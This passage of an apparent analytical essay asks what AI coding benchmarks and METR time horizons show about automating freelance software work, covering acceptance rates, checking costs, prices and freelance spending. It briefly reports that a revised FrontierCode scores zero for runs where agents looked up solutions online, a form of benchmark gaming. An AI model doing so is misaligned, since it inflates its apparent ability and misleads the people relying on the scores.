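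Brand and Burnham concluded that high scores on these benchmarks would not mean that AI could automate whole professions. They expect people to hand more of the execution to AI and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents. Their argument applies equally to SWE-Lancer, although their review doesn't cover coding benchmarks.

There is some direct evidence that context matters. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. When they gave models less context for the remaining tasks, the models did worse. (GDPval also has dollar values, but they come from multiplying each task's estimated hours by the median wage for the occupation. Within one occupation, weighting by dollars and weighting by hours therefore give identical scores.)

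Self-contained instructions are a smaller problem if the claim is only about freelance work, where Brand and Burnham think they are more realistic. Even there, the jobs that suit a benchmark may be a small part of the market. For UpBench, Upwork's staff chose simple, fixed-price jobs with clear requirements, 90% of them priced between $10 and $200. Upwork (2025) reports that such jobs account for less than 6% of client spending on services through its site, though it has a commercial interest in people continuing to do the rest. The 6% figure also can't be applied directly to SWE-Lancer, because many of its jobs are larger than UpBench's.

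To estimate how much of an engineer's work an AI could automate, its score on self-contained jobs has to be multiplied by the share of the work that is self-contained. If an engineer spends 30% of their hours on jobs like Expensify's, an AI that could do 81% of those jobs could take over about 24% of the engineer's hours. The 30% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real share, which could also change as companies reorganise their work. Expensify already turns faults in its app into job posts that strangers can understand, and other companies would have more reason to do this if AI could do the jobs cheaply.

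Time horizons have the same weakness, because METR's tasks are self-contained too.

### Whether clients would accept the work

In METR's review of AI patches for SWE-bench Verified, project maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without revealing which were which, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each AI's approval rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, approval rates were still on average 24 percentage points below test scores. The gap ranged from 18 points in one project to 43 in another.

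The agents had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, as a freelancer would. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems, so it doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025. Subtracting 24 points from a 2026 model's SWE-Lancer score would therefore be a mistake, especially since SWE-Lancer's tests operate the whole app and should let fewer broken fixes through.

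Acceptance affects time horizons at least as much. When METR fitted its curve to maintainers' decisions instead of test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on these tasks fell from about 50 minutes to about 8. Neither number is precise, because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Part of the fall may also be due to maintainers rejecting some human patches too, since METR doesn't describe any adjustment for this. METR still considers it well established that automatic tests greatly overstate the horizon. Its data were too noisy to show whether the horizon also grows more slowly when maintainers judge the work.

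FrontierCode, a newer benchmark, directly tests whether maintainers would accept a patch. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote its tasks and listed what would make them refuse a patch, spending over 40 hours on each task. In one task, a program prints warnings from many places in its code, and the agent must write a single function for printing them and use it everywhere. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for only the first line of longer warnings and printed the other lines the old way. Users would see the same text, so an end-to-end test like SWE-Lancer's would pass the patch. The maintainer's rules reject it because if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of a longer warning would go there.

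In June 2026 Opus 4.8 had the highest scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A patch scores zero if it breaks any of the maintainer's essential rules and is otherwise scored on quality, so the share of acceptable patches is somewhat higher than these figures. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Their announcement gives no score for human programmers, though one would be useful given METR's experience with human patches.

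Models have improved quickly on this measure too. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on the hardest 100 tasks, according to LLM Reference's score tracker, *FrontierCode Main*. This is only loosely comparable with the June results because Cognition revised the benchmark in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the revised version gives zero to runs where the agent looked up a solution online. Cognition has since replaced that version with version 2.0.

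Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers on open-source projects write tests for one particular change, often after a long discussion, so a different solution that works may fail them. In SWE-bench Verified, METR found valid patches that failed the tests for only one of 27 issues, so overly strict tests offset little of the gap, at least on that benchmark.

Records from real projects are more favourable to AI. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?*, a 2025 study of changes meant to make programs faster, found that projects merged 57% of the agents' pull requests and 65% of the humans'. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents with human ones. Projects later reversed 6.1% of the changes written by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for people. Code from the five agents combined was also less likely than human code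 to contain signs of security problems.

However, people decide which jobs to give an agent and may choose the easy ones. Some merges probably also involve little review. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?*, half of the agents' merged changes were accepted within two minutes, compared with a median of over two and a half hours for human changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged performance fixes written by agents and found that nine made no significant difference or slowed the program. For 17 of the 28 fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked.

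Some clients may refuse AI work regardless of its quality. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* found that 66% of surveyed Upwork clients reported high trust in work from freelancers who use AI, but only 26% trusted work by AI alone. Upwork makes its money from freelancers, so it benefits from this result.

### What failed attempts and checking cost

When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that, in OpenAI's own paper, GPT-5 makes the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once an expert reviews the output and redoes the failures. By Lijo's calculation, review time alone would limit the speed-up to 3.6 times, even if the model never made a mistake.

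A client can use the same approach for a freelance job, trying the AI first and hiring a person if it fails. Write

- *H* for the freelancer's price and *k* for the cost of checking the freelancer's work
- *a* for the cost of an AI attempt
- *c* for the cost of any extra specification the AI needs and of checking its work
- *d* for the average later cost, per attempt, of extra mistakes that the check misses
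- *p* for the probability that the client accepts the AI's work

Hiring the freelancer straight away costs *H* + *k*. Trying the AI first costs, on average,

$$a + c + d + (1-p)(H+k)$$

so it saves money only if

$$p > \frac{a+c+d}{H+k}$$

Here is an invented example. An AI attempt costs $10, and the client's engineer costs $80 an hour. The engineer spends half an hour making the instructions clearer and an hour checking the AI's patch, for a total of $120. Checking a freelancer's patch takes half an hour, or $40. One AI attempt in 20 leaves a fault that nobody notices until it has caused $1,000 of damage, which adds $50 per attempt. The client therefore spends $180 on each attempt, and only $10 of that pays for the AI. Suppose the client accepts 60% of the AI's work at every price:

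| Freelancer's price | Break-even success rate | Freelancer only | AI first | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Over 100% | $140 | $236 | −69% |
| $250 | 62% | $290 | $296 | −2% |
| $500 | 33% | $540 | $396 | 27% |
| $1,000 | 17% | $1,040 | $596 | 43% |

This AI has an earn rate of 60%, but it saves the client much less than 60%, and the client loses money by using it on the cheapest jobs. The estimated savings on the expensive jobs are probably too high, because a larger patch usually takes longer to check.

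Faster checking can save as much as a better model. If the engineer could check a patch in 15 minutes instead of an hour, the saving on the $250 job would rise from −2% to 19%. With hour-long checks, the AI would need an 81% success rate to save that much. SWE-Lancer leaves out this cost because OpenAI paid engineers to write tests for every programming task in advance. A client who wants one bug fixed has no such tests and must write them or check the fix by hand.

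Retrying a task after the AI fails is worthwhile only if the second attempt is also likely enough to succeed. The second attempt is usually less likely to succeed than the first, because an AI tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as in METR's suite.

Feedback from an expert may help more than simply retrying. In UpBench, an experienced freelancer marked each AI submission against a list of requirements, and the agent could then revise the work it had failed. Yi and colleagues report these completion rates for web, mobile and software jobs:

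| Model | AI alone | After one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 63% |

They also give a formula for when such help is worth paying for. If a method with success rate *s₂* and cost *c₂* competes with a cheaper one that has success rate *s₁* and cost *c₁*, the more expensive method is the better choice for jobs worth more than

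$$V^* = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{s_2 - s_1}$$

If a round of feedback cost $20, it would be worth buying for Claude on software jobs worth more than $125, and for GPT-5 on those worth more than $200. Many of UpBench's jobs are cheaper than that. The formula treats a failed job as worth nothing, so it applies when the client has nobody else who could do the job.

Upwork's headline result was a relative increase of up to 70% in completion rates when agents worked with people. GPT-5 went from completing 20% of all the jobs to 34%, so it still failed about two thirds of them after feedback. Yi and colleagues didn't give the agents a second attempt without feedback, so some of the gain may come from trying twice. The agents also seem to have had access to the list of requirements, which would have made the jobs easier than they were as originally posted.

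As models improve, people will need to check less, but the time saved depends on how damaging mistakes are. Lijo models checking as a search in which finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it wastes 600 minutes later. A sensible worker would then spend about 20 minutes checking a model that is wrong half the time, 12 minutes on one that is wrong 10% of the time, and 1 minute on one that is wrong 1% of the time. In all three cases, about 0.85% of the finished work contains an error, because the worker uses the better model to save time instead of to catch more mistakes. Checking is worthwhile until the model's error rate falls below 0.85%. To be 95% confident that it has, the worker would have to check 352 pieces of work in a row and find no errors.

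Overconfidence makes the savings look larger than they are. In a small experiment, Lijo had an AI reviewer check figures in short business reports, each containing nine figures. When the instructions gave a tenth of the writer's true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per report than when they gave the correct rate. It also missed an error in 22.5% of the reports, compared with none at the correct rate. A manager who measured only the time spent would have preferred the reviewer that checked less. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave.

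A time horizon leaves out all these costs as well. The calculation also shows why a 50% success rate isn't a natural threshold for automation. In the example, the AI is worth trying on a $500 job if it succeeds more than a third of the time, but on a $250 job only if it succeeds more than 62% of the time.

### Prices after AI can do the job

Few clients will keep paying $500 for a job that an AI can do for $10. An AI that "earned" $400,000 on SWE-Lancer would therefore probably earn less than that in the market.

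Prices can also fall while people still do the work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most of them used AI, and most of those who did expected it to shrink their market. The study concludes that once clients use the same tools, the shorter working time becomes the basis for the price. If a freelancer used to charge $500 for ten hours and now needs two, a client who knows this may offer $100.

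Lower prices may lead clients to order more work. Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, made this point in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. How much more they order depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage increase in jobs bought for each 1% fall in price. If the elasticity *ε* is constant and prices fall to a fraction *r* of their old level, total spending is multiplied by *r* to the power 1 − *ε*. Suppose clients used to spend $1 million on a kind of job and its price falls by 90%:

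| Elasticity | Number of jobs | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | $316,000 |
| 1 | 10 times as many | $1 million |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | $3.2 million |

Past payouts can't show which row is right, but they are enough to calculate the saving on jobs that clients would have bought anyway, which is $900,000 in every row. The Remote Labor Index's autoflation measures this kind of saving. Any benefit from the extra jobs is additional to this saving.

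Whether people get any of the extra work is a separate question. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked AI spending to workforce records at 21,559 US firms. The firms that spent the most on AI increased their headcount by about 10% after adopting it, while those that spent little saw no significant change. The heavy spenders averaged only about $34 per employee per month in their first three months, so AI spending is unlikely to have caused all of that growth. Firms that were already planning to expand may have bought more AI. The study covers employees of all kinds, not just programmers.

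Falling prices are a problem for dollar scores but not for time horizons. A task that takes an unaided person ten hours still takes ten hours after AI has cut its price to $10. METR may find those hours harder to measure, though, because programmers who normally work with AI could become slower without it or harder to recruit for timings that exclude it.

### What has happened to freelance spending

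Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, so it can see what its customers pay freelance marketplaces and AI companies. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) analyses these payments from 2021 to 2025. Stevens works for Ramp, and outsiders can't easily check the results.

The sample consists of firms that paid freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. The share of their spending that went to these marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms had stopped using the marketplaces by 2025.

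Stevens estimated how far AI had replaced freelancers by dividing the firms into four groups, based on the share of their spending that went to freelancers just before ChatGPT came out, and comparing what happened to each group afterwards. In the group that had relied on freelancers most, every $1 drop in freelance spending came with about $0.03 more spending on AI. In the next group the figure was $0.30, and Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

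Ramp's *AI's first substitution* (2026) presents the $0.03 as a saving of roughly 25 times, but the published numbers don't quite match. Three cents per dollar would be a saving of 33 times. For the top group, Stevens reports that the freelance share fell by 15 percentage points and the AI share rose by 0.8 points, which gives about $0.05 per dollar, or 19 times.

A bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure the cost of doing a freelancer's job with AI. A firm that stopped paying freelancers may have given the work to employees or dropped it. Stevens couldn't see the cost of engineers who set up and run AI systems, and didn't count payments to Google or Microsoft. These omissions would make AI look cheaper than it is. On the other hand, firms also use AI for many things that freelancers never did. The AI share of spending rose more than five times as much as the freelance share fell,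 so most of the new spending can't have replaced spending on freelancers.

Some of the decline would probably have happened without AI. Every firm in the sample used freelancers in early 2022, and the top group used them unusually heavily. Many of their projects would have ended by 2025 anyway, and firms that started hiring freelancers later aren't in the data. Stevens also found that the top group's freelance spending had been significantly higher in late 2021, so it may already have been falling before ChatGPT. The analysis is good evidence that these firms moved away from freelance marketplaces, but weak evidence for any particular exchange rate between freelancers and AI. It also doesn't separate software from other work.

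Independent studies of software freelancers disagree about AI's effects. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research on a large freelance platform where postings for software and web development fell by 21% after ChatGPT's release, relative to work that AI was less able to do. Postings for writing jobs fell by 30%. The review also cites a study in which web developers completed more jobs and earned more on average. Both results could be true if clients posted fewer jobs but the remaining freelancers won more of them, or if the platforms differed.

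Experience may explain some of the variation. According to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), Teutloff and colleagues found that in fields where AI complements people, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. But skill doesn't seem to protect freelancers everywhere. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research finding that, in occupations exposed to AI, top-rated freelancers lost as much work and income as others, and possibly more.

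The fall in software postings came well before AI could do many complete jobs. Even GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the first ChatGPT, passed only 8% of SWE-Lancer's programming tasks. If AI caused the fall, it probably did so by helping clients and freelancers with parts of their work. SWE-Lancer gives no credit for a partly finished job, so a model with a low earn rate can still have a large effect on the market.
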